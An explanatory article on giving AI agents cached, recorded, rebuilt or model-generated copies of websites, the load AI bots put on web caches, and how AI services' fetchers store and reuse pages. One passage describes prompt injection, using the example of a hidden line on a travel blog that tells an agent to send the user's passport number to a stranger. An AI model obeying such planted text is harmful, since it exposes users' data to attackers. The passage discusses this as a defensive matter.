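# Serving AI agents cached or sandboxed copies of websites instead of the live sites

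## What does it mean to give an agent a copy instead of the live website?

An AI agent is a language model that fetches web pages or operates a browser over several steps to complete a user's task, such as looking up a timetable, filling in a form or buying something. It normally works on the live site, which is the website as its owner currently runs it, where pressing "pay" spends real money. A replica is anything served to the agent in place of the live site, such as a page saved ten minutes ago or a working imitation of a whole shop with its own catalogue and checkout.

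Two fairly separate groups use copies of websites. AI companies use saved pages to answer their customers' questions, while researchers build imitation websites where agents can practise and be tested. Both groups talk about caches and sandboxes, so it is easy to assume that one kind of copy has the advantages of another. Buying a train ticket shows the differences. *WebPageBench* (Emelyanov, Tikhonova and colleagues, 2026), a collection of imitation websites for testing agents, includes a task in which the agent must choose an economy ticket from Moscow to St. Petersburg for one passenger, add it to the cart and pay.

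### The path of one request

Suppose a user asks an AI model which trains leave Moscow for St. Petersburg on 4 October. To answer, the model needs the railway's timetable page, and a program at the AI company, the fetcher, requests that page over the internet. Some fetchers first read robots.txt, a file in which a site lists what automated visitors may read. Bandara, Gore and colleagues (2026), in *Towards an Agent-First Web*, date the file to 1994 and explain that it was designed for search-engine crawlers, programs that collect pages in bulk. Nothing enforces the file's rules. Chen, Canini and colleagues (2026), in *Fetch, Read, Reuse*, put test pages on their own servers and monitored the requests. Anthropic's was the only fetcher they saw request robots.txt. They saw no such request from OpenAI's, and none that they could attribute to xAI's.

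The request often first reaches a content delivery network (CDN), a group of servers in many places that keep copies of a website's pages. If the CDN has a usable copy, it sends that back, which is called a cache hit. On a miss, it forwards the request to the origin, the railway's own server, which has to produce the page. The origin can send a Cache-Control header with the page to specify who may keep the response and for how long. For example, max-age=600 sets an expiry time of ten minutes. *HTTP Caching* (Fielding, Nottingham and Reschke, 2022), the internet standard on the subject, calls a copy fresh until its expiry time and stale afterwards. A cache may reuse a stale copy only after checking with the origin, with some exceptions, such as when it cannot reach the origin.

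When the page arrives at the AI company, software turns it into text for the model, and some content can be lost. Chen and colleagues found no sign that the fetchers of OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI run JavaScript, the programs inside web pages, so a timetable that only JavaScript can display would not reach the model. The company may also keep the page. To test this, the researchers planted several secret codes in one page, then asked about one code from one account and a different code from a second account. All three services answered the second question correctly without sending the test server a new request. The second account's answer therefore came from a stored copy, and nothing in the answer indicated this.

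A copy can thus come from an AI company's own store. Developers can also choose this source deliberately. OpenAI's developer documentation page *Web search* describes a "cached" mode that searches saved web content without touching the live internet. A copy can also come from the CDN or the site itself. Bandara and colleagues propose that publishers put out an edition for agents alongside the one for people, at least during a long transition. A laboratory copy is entirely separate from the route between an agent and the live site. WebPageBench runs on a local machine and sends no traffic to anybody else's website.

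Where the copy is kept determines whose servers do less work and who controls the copy. A copy at the AI company takes load off both the CDN and the origin, while a copy at the CDN takes load off only the origin. The site still has to serve an agents' edition itself, though a plain text page should take less work to serve than a full one. The CDN works for the railway and follows its instructions. The AI company has no such duty, and Chen and colleagues found that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI largely ignored Cache-Control.

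### Four kinds of replica

What a replica can do depends less on where it sits than on how somebody made it.

A stored page is a saved response that a cache reuses for later requests. The cache files each response under the address and type of the request, so it can reuse the response only when the same request comes in again. This suits pages that change slowly and that many people request, such as a train timetable, luggage rules or refund terms. It works badly for the list of free seats on one train on one day, because quite possibly nobody has requested that page before, and if somebody has, the seats may have been taken since. OpenAI's *Offline web search for ChatGPT workspaces* (2026), a help page for organisations whose staff search only saved content, warns that pages may be incomplete or missing if they depend on scripts, accounts or frequent updates. It also warns that the agent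 may be unable to go deeper than the pages already stored.

A recorded site keeps the traffic of a whole browsing session. In *WEBLICA*, a project at Apple, Kar, Bachmann and colleagues (2026) let an agent browse a real site while their software saves every request and response. For the replay, they cut off the network, and the software answers each request with the recorded response that matches it. Requests contain timestamps and session codes that differ at every visit, so the software needs rules for which parts to ignore when matching. The agent gets the railway's real pages, menus and calendar, and can click through them offline, but it can reach only what was recorded. If the recorded session searched for trains on 4 October, the recording has no correct results for 5 October. If the session ran as far as payment, the software could even replay the confirmation page, but that page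 would show the seat booked during the recording, and no new seat would be booked.

A rebuilt site is a newly written, working imitation of a website with its own data, such as the rail site in WebPageBench. Its pages log each event, and the ticket task counts as done when the log meets seven conditions: departure city, arrival city, date, train, tariff, ticket in the cart, and successful payment. An agent that gets only the tariff wrong scores zero. The agent can fill a cart and pay, and the site keeps track of what it has done, but the cards and passengers are invented and the payment reaches no outside system. A rebuilt site can also simulate changing availability. *RSIAgent* (2026) describes a local practice page on which the free seats differ from one release to the next, and the agent has to choose the first release that satisfies the passenger's seating rule.

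Writing a copy of a website by hand is slow, and coding agents have begun to do this work. In *Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites* (2026), the coding agent starts from a picture of the landing page and is told to implement every page and feature and to keep fixing bugs until the site runs.

A rebuilt site differs from the original wherever its makers left something out or got it wrong. Emelyanov and colleagues list anti-bot defences, real payment systems and content that drifts over time among the omissions. Errors are harder to spot. In *Trace2World*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared rebuilt apps with recordings of people using the originals. In the Chinese app Meituan, tapping "Disable quick pay" opens a confirmation screen. One rebuilt version turned quick pay off immediately, so an agent trained on it would be rewarded for a shortcut that doesn't exist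 in the real app. Their own, more cautious method leaves a button visible but inactive when the recordings don't make clear what it does.

On a model-generated site, a language model writes each page in response to what the agent does, instead of retrieving a stored one. In *WebWorld* (2026), the model receives the instruction *I* and the history *h*ₜ of all pages and actions so far. It then samples the next page *s*ₜ₊₁ from a probability distribution *P*(*s*ₜ₊₁ | *I*, *h*ₜ), which it has learned from a large collection of browsing sessions. In *DynaWeb* (2026), the model first describes in words what the action changes, and the system then applies that change to the current page.

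A model-generated site can produce a page for any city, date or button. But a search for trains would return plausible departures that may not exist, and without a database behind the pages, nothing guarantees that a seat sold on one page is still sold three pages later. *Web World Models* (2025) addresses this weakness by combining a rebuilt site with a model-generated one. Ordinary web code holds the rules and the state, and a language model writes the content around them.

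### Reading and acting

All of these replicas can show the agent something about trains, with varying reliability, but none can sell the user a ticket, because a sale has to change the railway's records at the origin. *Securing High-Concurrency Ticket Sales* (2025) describes a ticketing system in which the passenger submits an order, and the system creates an order record and temporarily locks the seat. The passenger then pays through the payment service Alipay. The system changes the order from unpaid to paid and the seat from locked to sold only after Alipay notifies it. A replica can display "payment successful" and change its own records, but the passenger still won't have a valid ticket, because the conductor checks the railway's records.

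HTTP, the protocol that browsers and servers use, also distinguishes safe requests, which only ask for something, from unsafe ones, such as submitting an order, which may change something on the server. Fielding and colleagues require a cache to pass every unsafe request on to the origin and forbid it to reply before the origin has replied, so a CDN that follows the standard cannot fake a sale, even by accident. A recorded site deliberately breaks this rule, since the software of Kar and colleagues also matches and replays POST requests, the usual type for submitting a form. This is harmless in a laboratory, but it would leave a real customer without the ticket they thought they had bought.

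An agent can start acting on a site earlier than a user might expect. The ticketing system above locks a seat when it receives an order, before payment, so an agent that submits an order only to see the final price takes a seat off the market for a while. Some reading also requires nearly current data. A two-hour-old list of free seats is good enough for a user who wants to know how full the morning train gets, but it is a poor basis for a purchase. The agent could choose its train from stored pages, but it needs the live site from the seat list onwards.

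### Load, protection and practice

People want replicas for three purposes and often argue for all three at once. The simplest is to reduce the load on websites. According to Cloudflare, a large CDN company cited by Chen and colleagues, fetches triggered by questions to AI assistants rose more than fifteenfold during 2025. For this purpose, a replica has to produce cache hits, and it matters little whether its pages are trustworthy.

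Whether an agent reads a copy or the live site matters a great deal for the user's protection. The main danger to the user is prompt injection, which is text in a page or file that makes an agent follow an attacker's instructions. For example, a hidden line on a travel blog might tell the agent to send the user's passport number to a stranger. In *Codex CLI Web Search Configuration*, a blog guide to OpenAI's coding agent, Vaughan (2026) presents cached search as a mitigation because the agent reads from OpenAI's index and does not open arbitrary live pages. OpenAI is more cautious on its help page and warns that saved content can still contain malicious instructions. That must be right, because a faithful copy of a page includes any instructions an attacker hid in it.

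The site also needs protection from agents that press buttons. Wang and colleagues point out that an agent exploring a real app can change data on the company's servers or commit transactions. A replica helps if it handles the clicks itself and is sealed, meaning that no request from it can reach the internet.

Training and testing require the same conditions every time. In reinforcement learning, an agent attempts a task repeatedly, a program or another model scores each attempt, and the training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. This would be impractical with real train tickets, because someone would have to cancel the ticket after every attempt, and the free seats would be different by the next one. Kar and colleagues add that timeouts and bot detection make training on live websites unstable. Live sites are also slow. Local hosting and switching off animations cut the time per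 action in their system from about 1.5 seconds to between 50 and 150 milliseconds.

One replica can serve several of these purposes, which is probably why people confuse them. A sealed practice copy of a railway's booking site keeps all of the agent's requests off the live site, prevents accidental orders and can be reset on demand. But it can't book a real ticket for someone who has to be in St. Petersburg on Sunday.

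The purposes conflict most plainly over the age of the copy. An old page is a defect for a user with a question, but a test needs pages that stay the same so that people can compare this month's agent with last month's. Booking forms reject past dates, however, so WebPageBench moves the dates in a task forward before a run, both in the agent's instructions and in the conditions for success. The ticket for 4 October becomes a ticket for a later date, while the rest of the copied railway site stays the same.

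## How much load do AI agents put on websites, and why do ordinary caches absorb so little of it?

AI bots make a fairly small share of all web requests, but they cause a disproportionate amount of work because caches can answer few of their requests. Most of these bots are crawlers, which mainly gather training data. Fetchers, which act on a user's question, are a smaller but faster-growing group.

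### Counting the requests

The largest figures in circulation count all bots, not just AI agents. *Why we're rethinking cache for the AI era*, an April 2026 post by Wildani and Ahmad on Cloudflare's blog, reports that 32% of the traffic on the company's network is automated. That includes search engines, ad networks and services that check whether a site is up, as well as AI. PPC Land's *Cloudflare and ETH Zurich say AI bots are breaking the web's cache* (2026), a trade-press article on the post, ends by wrongly attributing the whole 32% to AI bots, though it also puts them at only 4.2% of requests for HTML pages on Cloudflare in 2025. Figures from the security company Imperva, which also don't isolate AI agents, put automated traffic among its customers at 51% in 2024 and over 53% in 2025, according to *terms.txt* (2026), a proposed protocol for agents' access to websites.

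AI bots account for a few percent of traffic on Cloudflare's network, but Cloudflare reported that they made over 10 billion requests a week in April 2026, or more than 16,000 every second.

Wildani and Ahmad found that crawlers account for 80% of the traffic from bots that identify themselves as AI. Their loose definition of crawlers also covers bots that gather pages for live answers, but most crawling is clearly for training. *terms.txt* reports that from July 2024 to July 2025, the share of AI crawler requests on Cloudflare that served training rose from 72% to 79%, while the share for search fell from 26% to 17%. Bandara and colleagues report that over the same year, requests from OpenAI's crawler GPTBot grew by 147% and those from Meta's crawler by 843%.

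The growth of fetcher traffic is clearer than its level. The fifteenfold rise on Cloudflare during 2025 probably began from a low base, because only about 4% of AI crawler requests that July were for anything other than training or search. Chen and colleagues note that fetchers already made up about a fifth of AI bot traffic at Fastly, another CDN, by mid-2025. The two companies have different customers and may classify bots differently, so averaging their figures would be unwise.

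Counts based on bots' user-agent strings are also too low. Chen and colleagues found that xAI's fetcher sends the user-agent string of an ordinary browser, so a site that classifies visitors by that string would count its requests as human. They checked 100 of these requests at random, and only 38 came from hosting providers, where one would expect a company's software to run.

### What a request costs

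Bots made about 35% of page views at Wikimedia, the organisation behind Wikipedia, but over 65% of its most expensive requests, according to Wikimedia figures that Chen and colleagues cite. If both percentages describe the same traffic, a bot's page view was about three and a half times as likely as a person's to be an expensive one. The figures cover all bots, so AI is responsible for only part of the difference.

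The Wikimedia Foundation's slides *Bot traffic at Wikimedia* describe five caching centres backed by two primary data centres. The caching centres can often answer people's requests, because many people read the same articles. AI crawlers disproportionately request rarely read pages, which the caching centres often don't have. Requests for missing pages must travel on to the primary data centres, which makes them more expensive to serve.

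A surge of human readers is much easier to handle. When Jimmy Carter died in December 2024, his English Wikipedia page had more than 2.8 million views in a day, and Wikimedia coped, according to The Signpost (2025), Wikipedia's community newspaper. But so many people played a 90-minute video of a 1980 presidential debate that network traffic doubled and some of Wikimedia's internet connections filled up for about an hour. Caching spares the origin server from producing the same content repeatedly, but the data still has to be sent to each visitor. This matters for AI traffic too, because Wikimedia's bandwidth use has risen by 50% since January 2024, largely because of bots.

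Small sites have less capacity to handle this traffic. *Protecting Small Organizations from AI Bots with Logrip* (2025) describes the Community Science Institute, which publishes water quality data for New York State. Over 20 days, an estimated 80–95% of its traffic came from AI bots and crawlers, and the server slowed down for human visitors. The paper bases this estimate on requests for regional data that came from all over the world and followed mechanical patterns. These patterns are good evidence of bots, but weaker evidence that all of the bots belonged to AI companies.

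Some pages, such as shopping carts, cannot go into a shared cache because they belong to one visitor. The server has to run the shop's code for every request, and it can run only a limited number of these jobs at once, so real customers have to wait when bots take up the places. PPC Land's *AI bots hammered WordPress cart pages 3.75M times in a day* describes this problem using data from the hosting company Kinsta. According to Kinsta, most of these crawlers are stuck in loops rather than attacking deliberately.

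Other AI traffic should be easy to cache because bots request the same files repeatedly. Wildani and Ahmad cite Read the Docs, a host for software documentation, where AI crawlers downloaded large files hundreds of times a day. Read the Docs temporarily blocked crawlers, limited their rate, and reconfigured its CDN to cache more. The CDN's settings are part of the problem when repeated requests for the same file still reach the origin server.

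### How one-off requests empty a cache

A full cache has to remove a page whenever it adds one. The usual rule, which Cloudflare also uses, is to remove the least recently used (LRU) page, the one that has gone longest without a request. This works if a recently requested page is likely to be requested again soon.

Suppose a railway website's cache has room for three pages, and people keep requesting the timetable (A), the luggage rules (B) and the refund terms (C) in that order. Once all three are cached, every request is a hit. Now add a bot that requests one page after each human request and never requests the same page twice.

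| Request | Made by | Result | Cache afterwards, longest unused first |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | person | hit | B, C, A |
| X1 | bot | miss | C, A, X1 |
| B | person | miss | A, X1, B |
| X2 | bot | miss | X1, B, X2 |
| C | person | miss | B, X2, C |
| X3 | bot | miss | X2, C, X3 |
| A | person | miss | C, X3, A |

After the first request, every request from a person misses, because the cache evicts each page shortly before somebody wants it again. Meanwhile, the bot's pages take up space even though nobody will request them again.

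How many hits are lost depends on the size of the cache. If people cycle through *n* pages and the bot adds *b* new pages after each human request, LRU needs room for *n*(1 + *b*) pages to keep every human request a hit. In the example, that is six pages, twice the size of the cache. Real caches hold far more than three pages, and people don't request pages in such a regular pattern, so real sites lose only some of their hits.

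To illustrate how rarely AI bots repeat a request, Wildani and Ahmad cite Common Crawl, a public project that copies large parts of the web every month, where over 90% of pages have unique content. That figure describes what one crawl collects, but a CDN may receive requests for the same page from several crawlers. They also report that many AI crawler requests lead to errors or redirects. AI crawlers typically keep no browser cache and may run as many separate copies, so the same company can request a page again as though it were a new visitor.

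### Two ways to burden the origin

AI traffic reaches the origin through its own misses and through the extra misses it causes for people. If *H* is the number of human requests and *A* the number of AI requests, and *m*ₕ and *m*ₐ are the shares that miss, the origin must handle

*L* = *H* × *m*ₕ + *A* × *m*ₐ

requests. Take a site with 1,000 human requests an hour, of which 10% miss, so that the origin handles 100. Then 250 AI requests arrive, of which 70% miss, and they displace enough popular pages to push the human miss rate up to 12%. The origin now handles 120 requests from people and 175 from AI, 295 in all. Total traffic has grown by a quarter, but the origin's work has almost tripled.

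In this invented example, displacement accounts for only 20 of the 195 additional requests to the origin. A rule that protected people's pages perfectly would make those pages fast for readers again, but the origin would still receive 275 requests, so a remedy also has to reduce the other 175 additional requests.

### The experiment and the live network

In *Rethinking Web Cache Design for the AI Era*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025) injected AI workloads into a Varnish cache on a prototype CDN based on Wikimedia's architecture. Wikimedia uses Varnish to keep its most frequently requested objects in memory, as a Wikimedia speaker explains in the talk *Running Wikipedia on bare metal*. According to Chen and colleagues' summary of the study, the miss rate doubled when AI traffic made up 25% of requests and tripled at 100%.

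The overall miss rate can rise without pages getting slower for people, because AI requests miss more often and raise the average. If the 100% case contained only AI requests, they missed three times as often as human ones. A mix with 25% AI traffic should then have missed 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 3 = 1.5 times as often as before, if neither group's requests had evicted the other's pages from the cache. In the experiment, the miss rate doubled. Eviction probably explains some of the difference, although AI requests may also miss more often when there are fewer of them requesting the same pages.

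AI crawlers had a milder effect on a live network. Wildani and Ahmad compare the hit rate at a single Cloudflare node, one machine in the CDN, with and without the AI crawlers Cloudflare had identified. The hit rate was clearly lower with the crawlers, but they call the impact "still relatively limited". The comparison covers only one node and leaves out crawlers that Cloudflare failed to recognise. Even so, it is a reason to quote the doubled miss rate with the caveat that it comes from a prototype with injected traffic.

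The post's figures on agents also come from a model. To research a question, an agent searches, reads, refines its search and reads again. In the model, 70–100% of the pages in each round were new, and the agent's accuracy generally improved from one round to the next. The post also claims that such agents scrape the same content repeatedly, which contradicts the model's results.

Even if every page an agent requests is new to that agent, the CDN can have it cached because other agents requested it earlier. If many people ask their AI models about the same train strike, each agent will read the railway's announcement for the first time, but the origin may have to produce it only once. An agent working through obscure technical manuals will get far fewer cache hits. The model describes how one agent searches, but the load also depends on how much different users' questions overlap.

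### Better rules for removing pages

One proposed remedy is to replace LRU. *SIEVE* (2024) describes a simpler rule that required changing fewer than 20 lines of code, on average, in each of five existing cache libraries. SIEVE keeps pages in order of arrival and marks a page when somebody requests it again. To make room, a pointer moves from older pages towards newer ones, clearing marks until it reaches an unmarked page, which it removes. A page that a bot requests only once is never marked, so SIEVE tends to remove it quickly. S3-FIFO, a related rule, first puts new pages in a small queue and filters out those that nobody requests a second time.

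In the railway example, if a SIEVE cache starts with A, B and C, all marked, the first bot page pushes out A and the second pushes out C. The luggage rules page (B) stays in the cache and produces a hit every round, so people get one hit in three requests, while under LRU they soon get none.

Wildani and Ahmad are more hopeful, as their initial experiments indicate that the cache eviction algorithms SIEVE or S3-FIFO could keep the human hit rate the same with or without AI traffic. *Beyond Bot Labels* (Kim, Seo and Jeong, 2026) reports that Zhang and colleagues also found that the human hit rate held steady under artificial AI scans, even as the overall hit rate fell, but the paper's own tests gave less favorable results.

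The researchers replayed 12.7 million requests from the logs of a Polish online shop through a simulated cache with room for about 5,780 pages, or 1% of the addresses in the logs. They then added 2.5 million requests from three kinds of artificial bot. Two kinds scanned pages that few people visit, one of them disguised as a browser, and the third repeatedly requested a small set of unpopular pages. With LRU, which evicts the least recently used page, the shoppers' hit rate fell by 4.26 percentage points from about 87%, so their misses rose by roughly a third. The hit rate fell by 3.48 points with SIEVE and 3.54 with S3-FIFO, and the three other eviction rules tested did worse than both.

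The repeating bot is one likely reason for the disagreement. SIEVE is good at discarding pages that are requested only once, but when a bot keeps requesting the same unpopular page, SIEVE marks it as visited, just as it would for a human reader. The artificial bots were also deliberately aggressive. Only about 1% of the crawlers in a second shop's logs made requests as fast. Better rules for removing pages are worth having and take little effort to add, but they probably won't shield people completely.

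### Who does the damage

In the same study, the researchers traced which visitors push the pages that shoppers need out of the cache. Whenever a shopper missed a page that had been in the cache, they attributed the miss to the session whose request had last pushed that page out. They checked the method by removing 539 sessions one at a time and replaying the logs. The sessions with the most misses attributed to them were generally those whose removal helped shoppers most.

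In the original logs, without the artificial bots, the top 1% of sessions caused 48.8% of the harm. Within that 1%, sessions without a bot's name caused 49.1% of the harm. Some of these involved the shop's administration pages, so they weren't all bots in disguise. But 75 sessions with browser names each visited hundreds to tens of thousands of different addresses, and together they caused 11% of all the harm. A filter based on names therefore misses much of the harm. The logs date from 2019 and 2020, before ChatGPT existed, so they can't show how much harm AI agents do today.

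Keeping the worst sessions out of the cache also makes the origin send more data. Kim and colleagues simulated sending these sessions, up to about 20% of all requests, straight to the origin. The hit rate for the remaining shoppers rose by 1.04 percentage points, though 0.31 of that came only from a change in which shoppers were counted. The origin had to send 12.6% more data in total. When these sessions could read from the cache but not add pages to it, the increase shrank to 1.8%, but the shoppers' hit rate ended up 0.65 points lower than with no intervention. LRU treated each stored page these sessions read as recently used and kept it longer.

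Crawlers can even help shoppers, because they may load pages into the cache that shoppers request next. With a cache five times as large, sending every session with a bot's name to the origin lowered the shoppers' hit rate by 0.27 percentage points. These sessions again accounted for up to 20% of requests.

### A separate cache for AI

Wildani and Ahmad expect the best long-term solution to be a separate cache for AI traffic. People would keep using the fast caches near them, while requests for live AI answers would go to larger caches that are somewhat slower but keep pages fresh. Training crawlers don't need immediate responses, so they could read from slow storage near the origin or wait in a queue until the site is less busy. Zhang and colleagues likewise propose separate policies or tiers for AI traffic, with caches acting as lightweight filters that preserve the pages people share.

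A separate cache for AI traffic could reduce the load that both humans and AI agents put on the origin. In the earlier example, the origin handled 295 requests an hour. If the separate cache brought the human miss rate back down to 10% and cut the AI miss rate from 70% to 40%, the origin would handle 200, with 100 from each group. The lower AI miss rate is plausible if the second cache is big enough to keep rarely read pages for a long time. The first crawler to go through a newspaper's archive would still cause misses, but the next company's crawler could read the cached copies.

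Wildani and Ahmad give no measurements of such a cache, however, and their employer sells tools for managing AI traffic. The design also depends on recognising AI traffic. Requests like those from xAI's fetcher, which carry a browser's name and often come from outside data centres, would probably end up in the human cache. A training crawler can come back at night, but a request made for a user who wants to know whether a train is running cannot wait in a queue.

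A CDN matches requests by address, but an AI company can also recognise when two users want the same information. *Asteria* (2025) describes a cache on the agent's side that matches requests by meaning. On search workloads, it reached hit rates of over 85% with almost the same accuracy as a system without a cache. Real users may ask more varied questions than those in the test workloads. But the result suggests that the information agents need overlaps more than the addresses they request, and that a cache on the agent's side could achieve much of the saving before requests reach the CDN.

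## What stored pages do AI services already answer from?

OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI already store the pages their fetchers download and reuse them to answer other customers' questions. A copy lasts from about half an hour to several days, depending on the company. Many chatbots also rely on search indexes, which can hold a page for weeks after its site has gone offline. Some organisations choose saved pages as a security setting, but most users get them without asking. The companies publish little about how this works, so the best evidence comes from researchers who set up their own websites and watched how the AI services used them.

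### Planting codes in test pages

Chen and colleagues ran the most detailed of these tests between 15 September and 10 November 2026. They put the same pages on two websites, one behind Cloudflare's CDN with caching switched off and one with no CDN, to check that the CDN wasn't causing the results. A typical page was 2 KB of prose containing secret codes. Each page's address included a tag for the service under test, so the researchers could match their questions to requests in the server's log, including the browser-like requests from xAI.

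As in the two-account test, if a service answered correctly about a new code and the log showed no new request, the service had used a stored copy. In other tests, the researchers changed the page between two questions, or made the server return an error and then fixed the error.

Most of the tests went through the companies' APIs, the interfaces that developers use, with one model each from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI.

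| | OpenAI | Anthropic | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Page requests per question (median) | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Requests robots.txt | no | yes | none seen |
| Waits as long as Retry-After specifies | no | doesn't retry | no |
| Shares copies between accounts | yes | yes | yes |
| Follows Cache-Control | no | only no-store, since mid-October | no |
| Updates start to reach answers after | about 30 minutes | a day or more | a day or more |

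This is strong evidence of what the services did with these pages but weaker evidence about the rest of the web, because both sites were new and the companies may treat an established newspaper differently. On public sites, the researchers could repeat only the tests of file types and outdated answers, and they could see the answers but not the server logs.

### Requests, retries and robots.txt

xAI's fetcher sends its six or so requests at the same time, so they aren't retries after a failure. Even a page that didn't exist received at least four. In total, xAI's requests came from 7,774 internet addresses on about 1,260 networks, which makes it hard for a site to limit them.

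An overloaded server can return an error with a Retry-After header, which specifies how long to wait before trying again, but clients can ignore it. When Chen and colleagues set a wait of ten seconds, OpenAI's fetcher retried too early after one type of error and did not retry after another. Anthropic's fetcher made only one request. Not retrying reduces the load on the server, but it also lets a fault lasting one second keep a page out of an answer.

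The companies disagree about whether robots.txt applies to pages fetched for a user. OpenAI says in its crawler documentation that the rules "may not apply" to ChatGPT-User, its fetcher, because users initiate the visits. Earlier documentation included ChatGPT-User among the bots site owners could manage through robots.txt, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI revises ChatGPT crawler documentation with significant policy changes*. Search Engine Journal reports that Perplexity's fetcher generally ignores the file for the same reason, while Anthropic says that all three of its bots respect it.

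OpenAI's argument is partly reasonable, since a browser doesn't check robots.txt when a person opens a page. But it is weaker once OpenAI keeps the page, because the first user initiated a visit while the next user gets an answer from a collection of saved pages, which is closer to how a search engine works.

Chen and colleagues found that Anthropic's fetcher reads robots.txt before its first page request and then reuses that copy for about an hour, so a new rule can take that long to work. Their robots.txt allowed every bot to read everything, so the tests don't show whether the fetcher obeys a ban.

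### Who gets the copy

All three services shared copies between accounts in every completed API trial, even when the second request came from the United States. They also shared copies between different models. Google's Gemini downloaded the page again each time, though the researchers could run this check only a few times. The test pages were new, and according to Google's documentation, its tool fetches pages live only if they are not already in its index.

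The consumer apps varied more. ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral's app reused stored pages across separate logins in all three trials. Gemini's app reused a page only for the same login, and DeepSeek, Qwen and Meta AI downloaded it again for every question. Grok's app reused pages in only some trials, while xAI's API did so every time, so a company's API results don't reliably show how its app behaves.

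Sharing a stored copy saves work for both the website and the AI company, but a publisher that charges per fetch gets paid only once, no matter how many answers use the copy.

### Do the site's caching instructions matter?

Besides an expiry time, the Cache-Control header can carry other instructions. The strictest, no-store, forbids caches from keeping the page. The no-cache instruction lets a cache keep the page but requires it to check with the origin before each reuse, and private lets only the user's own browser keep it.

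Chen and colleagues served pages with 19 settings and asked AI services about each page again after 2.5 to 80 minutes. OpenAI reused every page for about half an hour and then downloaded it again, whether the page's header forbade reuse or allowed it for an hour. xAI reused every page for the full 80 minutes.

Anthropic did the same as xAI until 15 October. From 17 October, its fetcher downloaded no-store pages again for every question, in all six runs, but it still reused pages marked private or no-cache. A company can evidently start to follow one of these instructions within days, without any new technical standard. Findings like these can therefore go out of date quickly.

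Anthropic followed the no-store instruction less consistently on public sites. Only 42% of its answers about no-store pages complied, and the rest came from copies at least a day old. One test used a public no-store page run by NIST, the US standards institute, with a counter that goes up every minute. Anthropic's fetch tool usually returned a copy from 24 October, which was more than ten days old, but sometimes returned the current value. The researchers could not explain why it treated this page differently from their own.

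Anthropic warns in *Web fetch tool*, its documentation for developers, that the tool caches pages and may not return the latest version. It adds that the caching may change over time to suit different types of content and patterns of use.

To keep its copy of a page current, an HTTP client can also send the copy's date with its request. If the page hasn't changed since then, the server replies with a short "not modified" message instead of the whole page. None of the three API fetchers used this method in the tests, and they downloaded the whole page every time they returned to one.

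### How long a correction takes

If a railway corrects a wrong departure time, an AI service that answers from a stored page may still give the old one. In Chen and colleagues' tests, OpenAI's answers began to include corrections after about half an hour. In a separate test, xAI's fetcher downloaded pages again after 32 to 33 hours. Anthropic kept every copy of an ordinary HTML page for more than three days.

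OpenAI's half hour is a minimum, because even when a follow-up question caused its fetcher to download the new version, about 60% of the answers still quoted the old one. The researchers suspect that OpenAI's tool answers from the copy it already has and uses the download to update that copy for the next question. The outdated answers used about a third fewer input tokens (the pieces of text a model reads), as if the model had never received the new page. If they are right, the passenger whose question triggers the download gets the wrong departure time, which is corrected only for the next person who asks.

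Another experiment fits this explanation. The researchers chose eight public web addresses that return a steadily rising number, such as the Bitcoin block count, and asked each service for the current values every 45 minutes for about three days. Google's answers were usually up to date. OpenAI's were typically about an hour behind, xAI's about eight hours and Anthropic's about eleven. If OpenAI simply replaced its copies every half hour, its answers should have been less than half an hour old. The result is much closer to the delay of at least 45 minutes expected if each question received the copy from the previous one.

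Anthropic's API reports when it retrieved each page, so the researchers could check the age of its copies of real websites. They asked about 90 homepages that change often. The copy was more than an hour old in 65% of the answers and more than a week old in 7%.

This can mislead people who have good reason to trust the source. Classmethod's *The story about how Claude's Web Fetch tool doesn't necessarily return the latest information* describes a user who asked Claude about limits in the chat program Slack. Claude linked to the correct page of Slack's documentation but gave the limits as 101 rows and 10,000 characters, when the page listed 201 rows and 20,000 characters. Switching to another model and asking it to investigate again didn't correct the answer. The author concludes that a stored page was the most likely cause, and that since Anthropic's models share their stored pages, a different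 model would be expected to give the same wrong answer.

### Remembered errors

The services also cache errors. Chen and colleagues had their server return an error for a new page, asked the services about the page, then repaired it and asked again. Anthropic's fetcher didn't request the page again during the test, which lasted up to about 11 hours, and Claude kept reporting that the page was broken. OpenAI's fetcher waited about 25 minutes before trying again. Even once it had downloaded the working page, 70% of the answers still quoted the original error.

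xAI noticed the repair promptly when the original error was "service unavailable" or "forbidden", but not when it was "not found". Its fetcher never went back to those pages during the test.

A stored error can harm a website more than an outdated stored page. Yesterday's train timetable is probably still mostly right. But if the railway's server fails for a minute while somebody asks an AI model about the timetable, the model may tell passengers for hours that the page doesn't work.

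### What gets lost before the model reads the page

A fresh copy can still be incomplete. In the tests, OpenAI's fetcher downloaded Markdown, XML, CSV and Word files but rejected them as unsupported because of the file type the server declared. When the researchers sent exactly the same text labelled as plain text, it worked. A railway that publishes its timetable as a CSV file could make it readable for ChatGPT by labelling it as plain text. Anthropic and xAI read all eight formats tested.

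None of the three services passed on text inside a page's script blocks, even when it was readable without running any code. Sites commonly use these blocks for JSON-LD, a format that describes their content to search engines and other software. About 40% of the popular homepages the researchers checked contain JSON-LD, so the services omit these descriptions for many sites.

Only xAI cuts off long pages. It reads the first half megabyte and ignores the rest without telling the user, although its fetcher downloads the whole page several times. The median homepage in the study was 158 KB, so this limit probably affects few ordinary pages, but it could cut off a long report or a full timetable. OpenAI and Anthropic found codes placed throughout a 2 MB page. The researchers spent about $400 on API calls in total and could test long pages only a few times. They did not test images or video.

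### Copies that outlive the website

The copies considered so far come from fetchers, and most last hours or days. Chatbots can also use search indexes, which hold pages for longer. For *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens*, Seiden, Kim and colleagues (2026) set up 20 websites about invented people and companies, and gave each automated visitor slightly different facts. Two crawlers might get different home towns for the same painter, for example. If a chatbot later named one of those towns, its information had to come from what the crawler given that town had collected.

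After two months, the researchers asked 22 chatbots about the sites, and 18 returned some of the planted facts. The researchers then took ten sites offline and gave the other ten a robots.txt file that banned all bots. When they asked again after one and two weeks, 12 of the 18 chatbots still returned content from both groups.

In ten of the 18 chatbots, at least some of the facts came from the crawlers of Google, Bing or Brave. Claude's came from Brave. A publisher that wants to keep its pages out of such a chatbot may also have to leave the search engine, which few publishers can realistically do.

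Excluding matches the researchers discarded as unreliable, the chatbots' answers still contained 461 planted facts after the ten sites had been offline for a week and 280 after two weeks, compared with 707 two weeks after the sites came back. The services were apparently dropping the missing pages gradually. The robots.txt ban had much less effect, with 739 facts after one week, 652 after two, and 790 two weeks after the ban ended.

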